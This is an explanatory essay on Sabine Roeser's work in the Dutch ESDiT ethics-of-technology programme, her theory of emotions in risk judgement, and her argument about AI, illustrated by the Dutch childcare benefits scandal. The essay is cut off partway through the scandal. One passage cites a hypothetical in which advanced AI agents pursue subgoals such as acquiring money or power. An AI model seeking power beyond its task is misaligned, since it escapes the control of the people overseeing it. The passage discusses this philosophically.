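# Sabine Roeser's role in the Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies research programme

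## The programme, Roeser's posts in it and the 2023 book

Sabine Roeser is professor of ethics at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) in the Netherlands, where she has worked since 2001. She writes on risk, emotions, moral intuitions and art. According to her TU Delft profile, before joining the university she earned degrees in painting, philosophy and political science and began a doctorate in metaethics, the study of what moral judgements are and whether anyone can know them to be true.

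She is also one of six principal investigators (the senior researchers who jointly lead a grant) in Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies (ESDiT). In this ten-year Dutch research programme, philosophers from several universities study technologies such as artificial intelligence, robotics, synthetic biology and climate engineering. They are particularly interested in how these technologies affect the concepts people use to judge them, for instance what "responsibility" means once a weapon picks its own targets. Philip Brey, professor of philosophy and ethics of technology at the University of Twente, leads the programme.

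### Funding, partners and aims

The Dutch Ministry of Education, Culture and Science funds ESDiT through its Gravitation programme, which supports large research consortia for ten years. The Dutch Research Council (NWO) runs the programme for the ministry. Zierse and Wassink reported in *Delta*, TU Delft's university paper, that NWO received 34 applications in the 2019 round and funded six. ESDiT got €17.9 million. Utrecht University's *Utrecht represented on all six Gravitation awards for groundbreaking research* lists all six awards. It names Brey as ESDiT's main applicant, with Roeser and Ibo van de Poel of TU Delft, Ingrid Robeyns of Utrecht, Peter-Paul Verbeek of Twente and Wijnand IJsselsteijn of Eindhoven as co-applicants. The other five grants went to projects on brain disorders, crop microbes, mental illness, environmental causes of disease, and cooperation between people and AI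 systems. No philosophy project had won Gravitation money before, according to the University of Twente's *Gravitation grant for innovative outlook on the social and ethical challenges*.

Seven institutions take part and add their own funding: the universities of Twente, Delft, Utrecht, Eindhoven, Wageningen and Leiden, and the University Medical Center Utrecht. The combined budget is €27 million and there are over sixty researchers, according to the University of Illinois, one of whose professors sits on ESDiT's scientific advisory board.

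The universities disagree about when the programme runs. TU Delft's project description, *Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies*, gives 1 January 2020 to 31 December 2029, as do the University of Illinois and the consortium's own podcast, ESDiT's *Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies*. Eindhoven University of Technology (TU/e) gives dates a year earlier, 1 January 2019 to 31 December 2028, in its research portal entry, *Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies (ESDiT)*. A second TU/e page with the same title gives January 2019 to December 2023, and Twente, the lead university, gives 1 September 2021 to 25 August 2025 on its project page, *ESDIT*. The Delft dates are the most credible, because NWO announced the award only at the end of August 2019, so nobody can have started work under it that January, and neither four nor five years fits a ten-year grant. The shorter periods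 may belong to a local budget or a batch of appointments, but neither university explains them.

In their proposal, which TU Delft reproduces in its project description, the applicants argue that technologies that emerged after the Second World War are now merging, and that the results could alter daily life, culture and institutions. They add that some of this upheaval may be welcome, since climate change and the depletion of natural resources require large changes anyway. But the new technologies also raise hard moral questions. Ethicists would normally answer these using concepts such as freedom, responsibility or the difference between nature and artefact, but the technologies put those concepts in doubt too. The applicants conclude that ethicists have to re-examine their concepts before relying on them, which they call a "reflective turn".

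The applicants therefore want three changes to the field. The first is general methods that work across technologies, because ethicists of technology have split into specialists on particular kinds of device. The second is a regular exchange with practical philosophy, meaning ethics and social and political philosophy. The third is new ways for philosophers and engineers to work together, both to improve the philosophy and to make innovation more responsible.

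The proposal divided the work into three research lines, on human beings, nature and society, and a fourth that was to combine their methods and draw out their implications for philosophy as a whole. The work was partly divided by university. Eindhoven's university paper, Cursor, reported in *Major grant for research into ethically responsible innovations* that researchers there took up human self-understanding. One of its examples was stem cell research with hybrid human-animal embryos, which unsettles the distinction between humans and animals on which much law and morality rests. At Wageningen University & Research, Vincent Blok coordinates the nature line, which includes doctoral projects on synthetic biology and on biomimicry, the deliberate imitation of nature in design.

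### Social and conceptual disruption

Members of the consortium worked out their key terms most fully in an introductory book, *Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies* (van de Poel, Frank and colleagues, 2023). They call a technology socially disruptive when it challenges existing institutions, social practices, beliefs or concepts. Every technology has some effect, but a disruptive one prevents an important part of society from carrying on as before, and disorder or upheaval follows. Their opening example is the contraceptive pill. Once women could reliably postpone or avoid pregnancy, families changed in size, people married later, and many more women took up long courses of study such as law and medicine.

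The consortium studies what its members call "deep" disruptions, which are changes to values, norms, institutions, human abilities and basic concepts. The business literature uses the word differently, for a new product that disrupts a market by making older companies obsolete. The members also warn against treating technology as a force that acts alone. A blockchain, a shared digital ledger that is very hard to tamper with, can serve tax evaders or help African farmers to register their land, depending on its design and its users' purposes. Disruption also affects some people more than others. If a bank decides on loans with a biased AI system, people who were already disadvantaged may suffer most.

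Conceptual disruption is a challenge to the meaning or use of a concept that may lead people to revise it. The standard example in this literature is brain death. Around the middle of the twentieth century, the mechanical ventilator made it possible for a patient to keep breathing, with a beating heart, while showing no responsiveness or brain activity. Before then, a person who lost one of these signs of life soon lost the rest, so doctors could treat them together. The new patients were alive if judged by their heartbeat but dead if judged by their lack of brain activity and behaviour. Doctors needed a practical answer because they had to know whether they were permitted to take organs for transplantation. A medical committee considered several options, including a new definition of death, and weighed the moral consequences of each. It then proposed a new concept, brain death.

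The doctors knew about the heartbeat and the brain, but they had no rule for classifying a body with that combination of features. More medical facts would not have supplied one, and any rule they adopted had moral consequences. The consortium therefore holds that ethicists must analyse what words currently mean and also ask which concepts people ought to use, a practice that philosophers call conceptual engineering. Van de Poel and colleagues allow that people may have good reasons to keep the old concept, or only to make it more precise, rather than adopt a new one.

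The book sorts conceptual disruptions into gaps, overlaps and misalignments. In a conceptual gap, no existing concept fits a new thing well enough to describe it or guide action towards it. The book's example is a humanlike robot. People get upset when someone kicks it, which would make sense if it were a person, but they also demand that engineers design it responsibly, and nobody thinks of persons as objects of responsible design. In a conceptual overlap, two conflicting concepts both seem to apply, as "natural" and "artificial" do to a genetically modified tomato.

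A conceptual misalignment arises when a concept no longer agrees with people's values or with their other concepts. An example is a military drone that chooses its own targets and hits civilians by mistake. On the traditional view, people are responsible only for what they control. The commander did not control the choice of target, and the drone has no awareness of what it does, so it seems that no one is responsible. Many people find that conclusion intolerable. One way to resolve this is to accept that such gaps in responsibility are not always bad. Another is to revise the concept of control. Some philosophers have proposed that autonomous systems must meet a standard of "meaningful human control", so that a human can always answer for what they do.

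The three kinds are better treated as ways of describing a difficulty than as categories into which every case must fit. Brain death, for example, is hard to place. In the chapter on social robots, Sven Nyholm and colleagues use the question "dead or alive?" to illustrate a clash between two concepts that fit about equally well, which makes the case an overlap. But the committee responded by adding a concept, which is the natural remedy for a gap. Van de Poel and colleagues concede in a note that the same example may be read in more than one way, and that the reading can depend on a moral judgement. Someone who thinks it a mistake to feel for a kicked robot, for instance, will see no gap there.

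Whether a technology disrupts a society's concepts also depends on which concepts that society already has. Some cultures, for example, do not distinguish between natural and artificial at all. The consortium's members therefore draw on non-Western traditions, such as the African ethics of Ubuntu, in which a person becomes a person through relations with others. They admit that their discussion remains mostly Western.

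### Roeser's posts

Roeser was one of ESDiT's five co-applicants in 2019 and has been a principal investigator ever since. She spoke publicly for the programme from the start. In TU Delft's *TPM participates in new Gravitation programme* (2019), she said that new technologies call for a fresh look at classic concepts such as freedom, justice and responsibility, and at how moral values can enter into innovation. Merel Postma interviewed her for *Research Professional News* about why that round of Gravitation grants had turned towards the responsible use of technology. Roeser and van de Poel told *Delta* that the award was "the cherry on the cake" of a decade of pioneering work, and a chance to go further into subjects they had already helped to establish. They thus presented the grant as a continuation of earlier work, which is useful to know when distinguishing that work from the programme's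 own.

Roeser was vice-chair of the programme from 2019 to 2024. She also sat on its management board. The foreword to the 2023 book lists her among twelve "current and former" members. It doesn't mark which were current, but she presumably was, since she was vice-chair at the time. Her 4TU.Ethics profile also has the label "Management team", but this seems to refer to the management of 4TU.Ethics, a joint ethics centre of the Dutch technical universities, rather than ESDiT's.

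The research lines that Roeser co-leads have changed. An undated profile on TU Delft's website, *Prof.dr. S. (Sabine) Roeser*, still calls her vice-chair of the programme and says she co-leads "the society line and the art track". The university's later profile lists "the emotions line and the art line" instead. It must date from after April 2025, because it gives that month as the end of her spell as acting dean. Society was one of the four lines in the original proposal, but neither emotions nor art comes up anywhere in the proposal as TU Delft reproduces it. Other lines have been added too. One 4TU vacancy is for a doctoral project in a "Conceptual Disruption" line, and another, for a postdoctoral researcher, mentions a line on new methods. The consortium evidently rearranged its work at some point, but TU Delft gives neither a date nor a reason. It also names the emotions line without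 describing its questions, members or results, so it is unclear whether the society line became the emotions line or Roeser moved from one to the other.

Roeser's posts show that she helped to win the grant, had a seat on the body that managed the consortium, and co-leads two of its research lines, one on emotions and one on art. She has long worked on both subjects, and neither was in the proposal. She may have persuaded her colleagues that the subjects mattered, or they may have chosen the subjects themselves and then asked her to take charge because she knew most about them. We can't tell from her posts which happened, or whether researchers in the other lines use her ideas.

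Within the programme, Roeser is one of three supervisors of a doctoral project on moral creativity, with Mandi Astola of TU Delft and Julia Hermann of Twente. 4TU advertised the vacancy for a candidate who would combine philosophical argument with collaborations between artists, philosophers and technology developers, with help from Waag Futurelab, which has experience in that kind of artistic practice. The art track has also led to an exhibition.

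Roeser also headed TU Delft's section for ethics and philosophy of technology from 2015 to 2020, and then the department it belongs to until October 2024. So for nearly all of ESDiT's first five years, she was running the part of the university where the programme's Delft philosophers worked. Van de Poel, the other principal investigator from Delft, was an editor of the programme's introductory book.

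### The book and her part in it

Open Book Publishers published *Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies: An Introduction* on 5 September 2023, in print and as a free download. Its eight editors are van de Poel, Behnam Taebi and Elena Ziliotti from Delft; Julia Hermann and Dominic Lenzi from Twente; Lily Frank from Eindhoven; Jeroen Hopster from Utrecht; and Sven Nyholm from Munich. The book is 186 pages long. Of its six chapters, the first introduces the terms and four apply them to social media, social robots, climate engineering and artificial wombs. Each of these four chapters covers the technology's effects on society, the concepts it disrupts, and the new problems this disruption raises for theory and practice.

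The chapter on social media shows how the method works. Ziliotti and her co-authors start from two concepts central to democracy: the *demos*, the body of citizens who govern themselves, and the public sphere, where they form their opinions and identify their common problems. The two used to cover roughly the same people. On social media, though, foreigners, companies and campaign groups can join the debates that set a country's political agenda, with about the same access as its citizens. Ziliotti and her co-authors therefore see a misalignment between a public sphere that has become international and a *demos* that is still national. They grant that foreign influence on politics is old, but consider its current degree unprecedented.

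The chapter on robots examines disputes over the concept of a moral patient, a being that one can wrong. Some philosophers would grant a robot that status only if it had feelings or intelligence of the relevant kind. Others would grant it if the robot consistently behaved as though it had them. On a third, relational view, a robot's standing depends on whether people in fact treat it as a member of the moral community. Nyholm and his co-authors do not choose between these views, but they take the dispute as a sign of conceptual disruption because most technologies provoke no such argument.

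In the last chapter, Hopster (2023) and six co-authors return to conceptual disruption as a general phenomenon. They discuss its different forms and possible responses to it, including conceptual engineering, and end with what studying it could contribute to the ethics of technology and to practical philosophy generally.

Roeser neither edited the book nor wrote any of its chapters. Of the other five principal investigators, Brey, van de Poel and IJsselsteijn wrote for it, while Robeyns and Verbeek did not. According to the acknowledgements, Robeyns helped to conceive the book and commented extensively on a nearly final version, Verbeek helped to conceive it, and Roeser, along with Joel Anderson of the management board, commented on earlier drafts. Her contribution was real but small, and nobody has recorded what her comments were or what the authors changed in response. She also signed the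 foreword, along with eleven others.

The introduction cites Roeser's published work only once. The citation is to the *Handbook of Risk Theory*, which she edited with three colleagues in 2012, eight years before the programme began. It appears in a list of established themes in the ethics of technology, as the reference for the acceptability and management of technological risks. The citation therefore recognises her work on risk rather than her theory of emotions.

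Emotions do come up in the book. In the chapter on social media, Ziliotti and her co-authors mention that platforms can spread "contagious political emotions". They cite a 2022 article by Steffen Steinert and Matthew Dennis, but not the article on emotions and critical thinking on social media that Steinert, Lavinia Marin and Roeser published that year. Nyholm and his co-authors describe Japanese owners who held funerals for their robot dogs when Sony stopped supporting the older models. They add that social robots require us to ask what emotions are. They take up that question in their discussion of robots' social and conceptual effects, where they do not refer to Roeser.

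The omission matters most in the introduction, because its example of a conceptual gap depends on an emotion. People feel upset when someone kicks a robot, and van de Poel and colleagues ask whether that response is appropriate but leave the question open. The response challenges the existing concept of a person much more strongly if it reflects a truth about how to treat the robot than if it is a mere reflex. Roeser had argued in her 2011 book, *Moral Emotions and Intuitions*, that emotions can be a source of moral knowledge, but the introduction does not use this argument.

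## Her argument that emotions reveal the ethical side of risk

Roeser worked out most of this argument before the programme began. Her 2011 book contains the theory of moral knowledge, and *Risk, Technology, and Moral Emotions* (2018) applies it to decisions about risky technologies. She argues that people judging whether a risk is acceptable should draw on emotions such as compassion and indignation, because these can help them notice moral considerations that the usual calculations leave out.

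### What the calculation leaves out

Risk-cost-benefit analysis multiplies the probability of each harm by its size and weighs the result against the benefits. Analysts have to make moral choices to do this, such as which effects count as harms and how much benefit offsets a death. They also assume that only the total matters, regardless of who bears the harm. Roeser and Steinert (2023), in *Emotions, Risk, and Responsibility*, argue that users of such methods rarely acknowledge the values built into them, and that the methods usually leave out autonomy, fairness and justice, both in who bears the risks and in how decisions are made.

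Others made this criticism long before Roeser did. According to *Uncertainty, Risk and Moral Emotions* in The Philosophers' Magazine, social scientists, psychologists and philosophers have argued for decades that risk is more than the probability of an unwanted effect. Roeser's own contribution concerns how people notice the aspects of risk that the numbers don't measure. She still wants to use numbers. In *An Emotional Deliberation Approach to Risk*, Roeser and Pesch (2016) also accept that every option carries some risk. For example, a house can collapse, but people without houses have no shelter.

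An invented example shows the problem. Option A exposes 1,000,000 people to a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, while option B exposes 10,000 people to a 1-in-1,000 risk. Multiplying the number of people by the risk gives 10 expected deaths in both cases. If the deaths are independent, both options also have a standard deviation of about 3.2 deaths. So if the benefits are equal too, the calculation gives no reason to prefer either option.

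Yet each person in option B runs a hundred times the risk of each person in option A. Suppose the 10,000 live beside a chemical plant that supplies the whole country, and nobody asked them before building it. Their indignation could draw attention to the fact that they bear this risk for other people's benefit and had no say in it, neither of which appears in the total. An official who lives far away might notice the same facts through compassion.

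The indignation could not settle the choice, though. Perhaps the 10,000 are well-paid workers who knew the risk and accepted it, in which case anger on their behalf may be misplaced. Perhaps nobody asked the million people in option A either, which may make option A worse in terms of consent. Indignation also doesn't determine how much weight fairness should have against lives. If option B caused nine expected deaths instead of ten, someone would still have to decide whether saving one life justified concentrating the risk. Nor can a feeling establish that 1 in 1,000 is the correct figure. An analyst could give extra weight to concentrated risks, but choosing that weight is itself a moral judgement.

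The example is also easier than most real cases because its probabilities are known. In *Emotions should be in the heart of complex political debates*, a Psyche essay for general readers, Roeser points out that decision-makers often have to compare scenarios without knowing how they will turn out. She thinks this takes both imagination and attention to feelings of responsibility and care.

### Emotions as a kind of moral perception

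Roeser calls her theory affectual intuitionism. She takes from ethical intuitionism the view that some moral truths hold whatever anyone believes, and that people can grasp them directly, without deriving them from one master principle such as "maximise happiness". She also draws on cognitive theories of emotion, which hold that an emotion can be both a feeling and a judgement. Someone who is indignant at the treatment of the 10,000 residents is upset and also judges that treatment to be wrong. Roeser sums up the theory in her 2020 reply to critics, also titled *Risk, Technology, and Moral Emotions*, by saying that ethical intuitions are "paradigmatically cognitive moral emotions".

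She compares this with perception, but only as an analogy. Moral truths depend on ordinary facts and are not extra items that an instrument could measure. Two options can therefore differ morally only if they differ in some fact, such as how the risk falls on people. Someone still has to notice which facts matter. Since Roeser rejects the idea of a master principle, she thinks people must do this case by case, and that emotions make them well suited to it. Roeser and Pesch suggest that fear can point to a threat to well-being and enthusiasm to a benefit, while sympathy can give insight into a fair distribution and indignation can be a sign that someone has imposed a risk on people against their will.

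Part of the evidence comes from the neuropsychologist Antonio Damasio. As Marin and Roeser (2020) recount in *Emotions and Digital Well-Being*, he found that people who lacked emotions because of a brain defect could no longer make sensible practical decisions or concrete moral judgements. This supports the claim that people need emotions to judge well, but it does not show that emotions inform them of moral truths. Something such as sleep can be necessary for good decisions without giving people moral information.

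Hayenhjelm (2020), in *Are Moral Emotions Key to Informed Risk Decisions?*, took Roeser to mean that moral knowledge requires emotions. Roeser replied that this was too strong. She wrote that someone can reason about ethics in the abstract without feeling anything, but needs emotion to judge a concrete situation well. Hayenhjelm had some grounds for the stronger reading, since Roeser and Pesch had written that risk emotions are "necessary" for grasping the ethical aspects of risk. Roeser's weaker claim is easier to defend and is enough for her practical purpose.

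Sven Nyholm, later an editor of the programme's introductory book, objected that Roeser's belief in moral truths is both controversial and unnecessary. Roeser agrees that a reader can accept her account of emotions and risk without it. She keeps it because she thinks it is the most convincing way to avoid relativism, according to which the residents and the owners of the plant might each be right by their own standards.

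### How emotional deliberation would work

Roeser thinks governments usually either ignore public emotion, as technocrats do, or treat it as decisive, as populists do. She and Pesch propose asking what the emotion is about, and they offer eight guidelines for public debates about risk. Most of these concern equality between experts and the public. Organisers should avoid putting experts on a stage in front of an anonymous audience, participants should answer one another as well as the panel, and experts should supply scientific information sparingly. Organisers should also explain beforehand what will happen to people's contributions, and the outcome must not be decided in advance.

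The remaining guidelines tell moderators to bring up values and emotions directly. When someone speaks angrily or fearfully, the moderator should ask a question instead of calling for calm. Roeser and Pesch suggest "What are you afraid of?" and "Under what conditions would you be less worried?" They also suggest asking participants how they would solve the problem if they were in charge.

In the invented case, a resident near the plant might reply that an explosion seems likely, and an engineer could explain the estimate. Another might say that the owners hid an earlier leak. An independent inspector might help with that concern, but better statistics would not. A third might ask why the plant isn't next to the people who profit from it, which is a question about fairness that the engineer has no special authority to answer. The officials would then know much more precisely what people object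 to, but they would still have to make a decision, and the guidelines contain no rule for making it when the objections conflict.

Roeser and Pesch's real example is a plan to store captured carbon dioxide at Barendrecht, in the Netherlands. Two ministers attended a local debate and told the audience at the start that its views made little difference because the decision was already made. People were furious, and the government eventually dropped the plan. The case supports the claim that some of the anger was about the procedure rather than the gas. It is weaker evidence for emotional deliberation as a remedy, because nobody tried it there. Roeser and Pesch predict that people who feel heard will accept outcomes more readily. Seven years later, Roeser and Steinert still called for research into how policy makers could best put the approach into practice.

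Hayenhjelm also doubted that the theory of emotions gives a reason to include the public, since one very competent person with the right feelings might see everything that mattered. Roeser concedes this in theory, but says that in practice everyone misses something and people in different positions notice different things. She also accepts the democratic argument for consulting those affected, but concentrates on what they may know, because others usually overlook it.

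### The objection that emotions are biased

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the psychologist Paul Slovic have given serious reasons for distrusting emotions about risk. They argue that feelings respond poorly to numbers. A vivid picture of a poisoned town may cause much the same dread whether the chance is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, which Sunstein calls "probability neglect". Slovic and his colleagues found that people use their liking or dislike of a technology as a shortcut for judging how dangerous it is, and named this the affect heuristic. On this view, compassion for everyone at risk is a reason to quantify risks carefully, because officials who follow such feelings may spend heavily on a frightening but tiny risk and neglect a less frightening one that kills more people.

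Many psychologists explain these errors with dual process theory, which distinguishes a fast, intuitive system of thought from a slow, analytical one that can correct it. Many of them assign emotion to the intuitive system. Slovic holds that laypeople have a legitimate rationality of their own, because they care about matters that experts' measures leave out, but he still thinks "risk as analysis" needs to correct "risk as feeling".

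Roeser grants that emotions can mislead, but denies that they are inherently more misleading than other capacities. She says that moral knowledge requires empirical knowledge to get the facts right, logic to argue consistently, and emotion to grasp what matters morally. All three are fallible, and each needs its own kind of check. She argues that neither experiments nor logic can replace emotional sensitivity in moral questions, just as experiments cannot test an argument's logic. She therefore interprets Slovic's findings differently. They show that emotions influence how people see risks, and some of that influence may come from values that the experts left out.

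This answers part of the objection. Roeser can accept that statistics correct a mistaken belief about probability and still maintain that they don't show whether people consented to the risk. But a single emotion often contains both a judgement about probability and a moral one. A resident who greatly overestimates the chance of an explosion may therefore feel more wronged than the facts warrant, and it can be hard to tell how much indignation would remain after the estimate was corrected.

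Steinert and Roeser (2020) examine several such difficulties in *Emotions, values and technology*. An emotion may persist against a person's own beliefs, as when someone fears flying while believing it safe. This example shows that a fear which survives the scientific evidence may simply be persistent, although Roeser and Pesch had suggested that such a fear is probably about something other than the science. People also predict their future feelings poorly, overestimating how strongly they will react to an event and underestimating how quickly they will recover from a bad one. That matters in a debate about a new technology, where participants have to imagine living with it.

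Steinert and Roeser add that a person may have several emotions about the same technology at once, and they treat this partly as useful evidence that values conflict. They worry more about emotions that groups share, which can harden a dispute and may rest on false beliefs or on values that nobody could justify. Their example, from the philosopher Mikko Salmela, is a racist group's contempt for immigrants. Salmela proposes that a shared emotion is sound only if the group's outlook is coherent and its members have not ignored evidence against it. Steinert and Roeser say this may not be enough, since a person can be rational in that sense and still be racist.

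Steinert and Roeser judge whether an emotion is reliable by its fittingness. Fear is fitting if its object is dangerous, and an engineer can do a good deal to find out whether it is. But indignation is fitting only if someone has done wrong, and to check that, people need the same moral judgement that the emotion was supposed to help them reach. Hayenhjelm had complained that Roeser offers no criterion for telling reliable emotions from unreliable ones. Roeser answered that the moral truths themselves are the criterion, although people can approach them only with fallible means. Her answer explains what makes an emotion right but does not give people a way to identify the right ones.

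Roeser instead proposes cross-checking emotions. Facts can remove a groundless fear, and compassion can expose a disgust that comes from prejudice. People can also use one feeling to reflect on another, as when they are ashamed of their envy, and they can listen to those who feel differently. These checks are useful, but they may all fail together in a group whose members share the same prejudice. Roeser acknowledges this danger, warning that agreement can blind people to their mistakes even more than disagreement does. She also replies, fairly, that philosophers who rely on reason alone have no independent test of their moral beliefs either. Roeser and Steinert leave how to distinguish appropriate emotions from inappropriate ones to further research. Her reply is therefore a good reason to ask what people's emotions are about, but a much weaker reason to trust any particular emotion.

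### Work from the programme's years

Since 2020 Roeser and her colleagues have applied the argument to engineering, business and online debate. Not all of this is ESDiT's work. Steinert and Roeser acknowledge an earlier NWO grant and a European Research Council project, and they submitted their article on 8 August 2019, before NWO announced the award to ESDiT.

Roeser and Steinert call emotions "gateways to values" and ask how universities, companies, policy makers and the public could use them. They imagine an engineer who feels uneasy about a cheaper design because it may be less safe. If the company lets its staff voice such unease, it may learn of the problem in time to change the design. For energy policy, they suggest an interactive dashboard where citizens try out different mixes of energy sources and see how each would affect other people. The dashboard would keep the numbers while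 making it harder to forget who bears the burdens.

Roeser and Steinert also discuss what to do when values conflict. Designers can set a minimum for each value and make trade-offs only above it, or give the values weights and rank them. Roeser and Steinert think that emotions can help by showing how much each value matters to people, and by helping opponents understand each other. They add that finding out what people value does not show that those values are justified. They open the chapter by mentioning that risky technologies can cause "social disruption", which is close to the programme's vocabulary, but in the acknowledgements they mention only Steinert's European grant.

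In the two papers on social media, Marin and Roeser argue that the platforms are too rationalistic because they were built around short written messages. Their argument addresses an apparent counterexample to Roeser's view, since online debate is full of emotion and often goes badly. Text carries information well but loses tone of voice, gesture and facial expression. Capital letters and exclamation marks are enough to convey outrage, but milder or more sympathetic feelings are lost. Marin and Roeser propose adding video and audio to online deliberation, with a transcript to read before voting so that charm does not decide the result. They also propose an AI system that would detect hurtful wording and show the writer a suffering face before the message is sent.

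Marin and Roeser say their explanation of why outrage prevails is a hypothesis that needs testing. They also admit that video has problems, since some people have radicalised themselves by watching YouTube. The author's note describes Roeser as co-chair of ESDiT, but the chapter has no funding statement, so it is unclear whether the programme paid for the work.

Marin's and Roeser's contributions to *Feeling and thinking on social media* (Steinert, Marin and Roeser, 2022) are part of ESDiT, according to its funding note. The three philosophers define critical thinking as trying to bring one's beliefs into line with the evidence while remaining willing to revise one's values and goals. Such revision can be painful. For example, people who see themselves as pacifists but notice belligerent thoughts may have to reconsider who they are. A critical thinker examines that discomfort instead of pushing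 it away. Since this is easier in some surroundings than in others, the paper turns from the individual to what they call affective scaffolding, the features of an environment that support or restrain particular emotions.

A classroom where students may safely make mistakes is one example. Many parts of social media have the opposite effect, because the platforms reward divisive posts and users come to treat opponents as enemies. Steinert and colleagues conclude that designers should change which emotions a platform encourages rather than try to remove emotion. They leave open whether critical thinking requires emotions or merely benefits from them, and say that only rigorous empirical studies could settle the question.

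This paper comes closer than the earlier ones to a way of sorting emotions, since it favours those that make people more open to other views. But people who aren't open to other views can still be right. The residents beside the chemical plant, for example, may be right even if they are angry and no longer willing to listen to its owners.

### Revising "risk" and "emotion"

Roeser's argument redefines "risk" and "emotion". "Risk" usually means the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Roeser and Pesch adopt the philosopher Niklas Möller's view that it is a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "cruel" does. On that view, the size of a risk is partly a moral question. In much of the research on risk, "emotion" means an unreflective reaction, but Roeser wants the word to include a kind of insight.

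This resembles the revision of concepts that ESDiT's members call conceptual disruption. Roeser and her co-authors do not draw the comparison in these works, so it is an inference, and it fits "risk" better than "emotion". The usual definition of risk conflicts with values that people hold, much as the traditional concept of responsibility does in the case of the autonomous drone, and Roeser recommends a better definition. Her claim about emotions is mainly about what they have always been. The ventilator made a formerly adequate concept of death fail, whereas Roeser thinks that the narrow concepts of risk and emotion were inadequate all along, and that disputes over technologies such as nuclear energy and carbon storage have made this easier to see.

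## Her application to AI and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Roeser has also applied her view of emotions to AI, in a paper with Maria Danielsen of UiT The Arctic University of Norway. In *Why emotions and works of art are pertinent to the assessment*, Danielsen and Roeser (2025) argue that AI systems cannot genuinely reason by human moral values because they lack the needs those values come from. They also argue that people who assess the risks of AI must draw on their emotions to see which values are at stake. According to the acknowledgements, Roeser's contribution is part of ESDiT, while Danielsen's university funded hers. The paper is philosophical and uses no new data. Its main example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax office wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters.

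### From needs to values to emotions

The argument about AI starts from the philosopher Soran Reader's definition of needs as requirements "without which our very being is at risk", so a being whose needs go unmet is damaged or incomplete. On this account, the most important human values rest on needs. Danielsen and Roeser give the example of trust, which people value because they need relationships and attachments.

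Danielsen and Roeser next draw on Martha Nussbaum, who holds that emotions are judgements of value about things that matter to a person's flourishing but that the person does not fully control. Someone who grieves, for instance, is responding to the value of a close relationship. Danielsen and Roeser add that emotions also involve the body, feeling and motivation, which Nussbaum emphasises less. They then combine the two theories in what they call the "needs-values-emotions nexus", in which human needs are a source of human values, and these values are a main source of emotions.

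Relying on Nussbaum is difficult here because she rejects universal needs as a basis for distributive justice. She and the economist Amartya Sen developed the capabilities approach as an alternative. But Danielsen and Roeser argue that her theory of emotions is compatible with the nexus, because her writings on emotion describe people as needy and vulnerable.

An AI system has no body and is not alive. Danielsen and Roeser infer that it has no human needs, so it cannot develop human values, and without those values it cannot have human emotions. They borrow an analogy from Nussbaum, who argues that an immortal being could not be courageous, since courage is a way of facing death. They allow that AI might partly take over reasoning about instrumental values, such as economic ones, but they think it cannot genuinely reason by values that concern morality, relationships or living well.

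AI has no needs, yet organisations use it for decisions that involve moral reasoning. Danielsen and Roeser therefore conclude that it should at most support the people who make those decisions.

### Can a system without needs apply human values?

A reviewer of the paper asked whether AI might have needs of its own, since it cannot exist without data. Danielsen and Roeser reply that a car needs fuel in the same sense, and that this need belongs to the people who want to travel.

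Danielsen and Roeser also consider a harder case, from a 2024 article by Bales and colleagues, who think some advanced AI systems are likely to act as agents that pursue goals. Such an agent might adopt subgoals, such as acquiring money or power to reduce crime or prove a theorem. Danielsen and Roeser grant that if the system needs these subgoals, they play the same part in AI as needs do in people. But they maintain that any values arising from them would still not be human or moral values, because human needs are directed at flourishing, whereas the system's subgoals serve a task that makes sense only in relation to human goals.

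This reply narrows the claim by allowing that AI might have needs and values after all, but they would be the wrong ones. That is a reason not to trust such a system's motives. It is a weaker reason to think the system could not apply human standards, because a person can apply a standard without sharing the motive behind it. An accountant who doesn't care about a charity's cause can still check whether it spent its money as promised.

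The argument also needs a premise that Danielsen and Roeser do not defend separately, namely that only a being with similar needs can judge well by the values that come from those needs. Suppose officials must decide whether to reclaim €10,000 from a poor family over a small error. The decision matters morally because of what the family needs, such as food and a home, and not because of what the officials need. Roeser's earlier theory also counts against the premise, since she holds that moral truths depend on ordinary facts and are true whatever anyone believes. If so, the origin of human values does not settle who or what can apply them.

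The analogy with courage does not settle the question either. An immortal being could not be brave, but it might still be able to tell a brave act from a reckless one. Danielsen and Roeser could answer that it would not understand what the brave person was risking. They might say that a judge without children can decide a custody case only because the judge knows from experience what it is to depend on others and to fear losing them. Nussbaum's view supports this answer, since she thinks that beings with no sense of mortality would not understand willingness to die for someone.

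This is a serious answer, but it makes a prediction that researchers could test by comparing how well people and AI systems judge the same cases. The argument also depends heavily on what "genuinely" means. If reasoning genuinely by a value means reasoning with feeling, the conclusion follows almost by definition, though the system's answers might still be good. If it means reaching good answers, the claim is empirical, and the nexus alone cannot establish it.

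Danielsen and Roeser also accept that engineers can build values into technology. They sum up the benefits scandal as "moral garbage in, moral garbage out" and say the developers should have used better, non-racist values. This advice assumes that a system without needs can embody better or worse values. It fits best with the more modest conclusion that people must choose the values and notice when a system fails to serve them.

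### What happened in the benefits scandal

Danielsen and Roeser trace the causes of the scandal to around 2005. In their account, the tax authorities built an AI system on racist assumptions, and it put families with dual citizenship and non-Western backgrounds under extra scrutiny. If such a family had made even a tiny mistake, it went on a blacklist and the system required it to repay enormous sums. Nobody in the government responded to the families' problems. Many families were ruined, marriages broke up, and many children were taken from their parents. The government fell over the scandal in 2021.

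Parliamentary investigators confirmed the injustice and the discrimination. They also found that the algorithm came into use later and did less by itself than this account suggests.

The law does date from 2005. A committee of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, described its origins in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice", 2020). The Council of State, which advises the government on bills, had recommended a hardship clause that would let officials depart from the rules in distressing cases. The cabinet refused, arguing that the benefits office had so many payments to make that it would have to work like a machine. Parliament passed the law without the clause.

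Officials then adopted an "all-or-nothing" approach, under which a parent who got a detail wrong could lose the whole benefit. Suppose childcare costs €12,000 a year and the state pays €10,000, but the parent pays only €1,500 of the remaining €2,000. If the benefit fell in proportion to the costs actually paid, the parent would have to return about €420. Under the all-or-nothing approach, the parent would have to return all €10,000.

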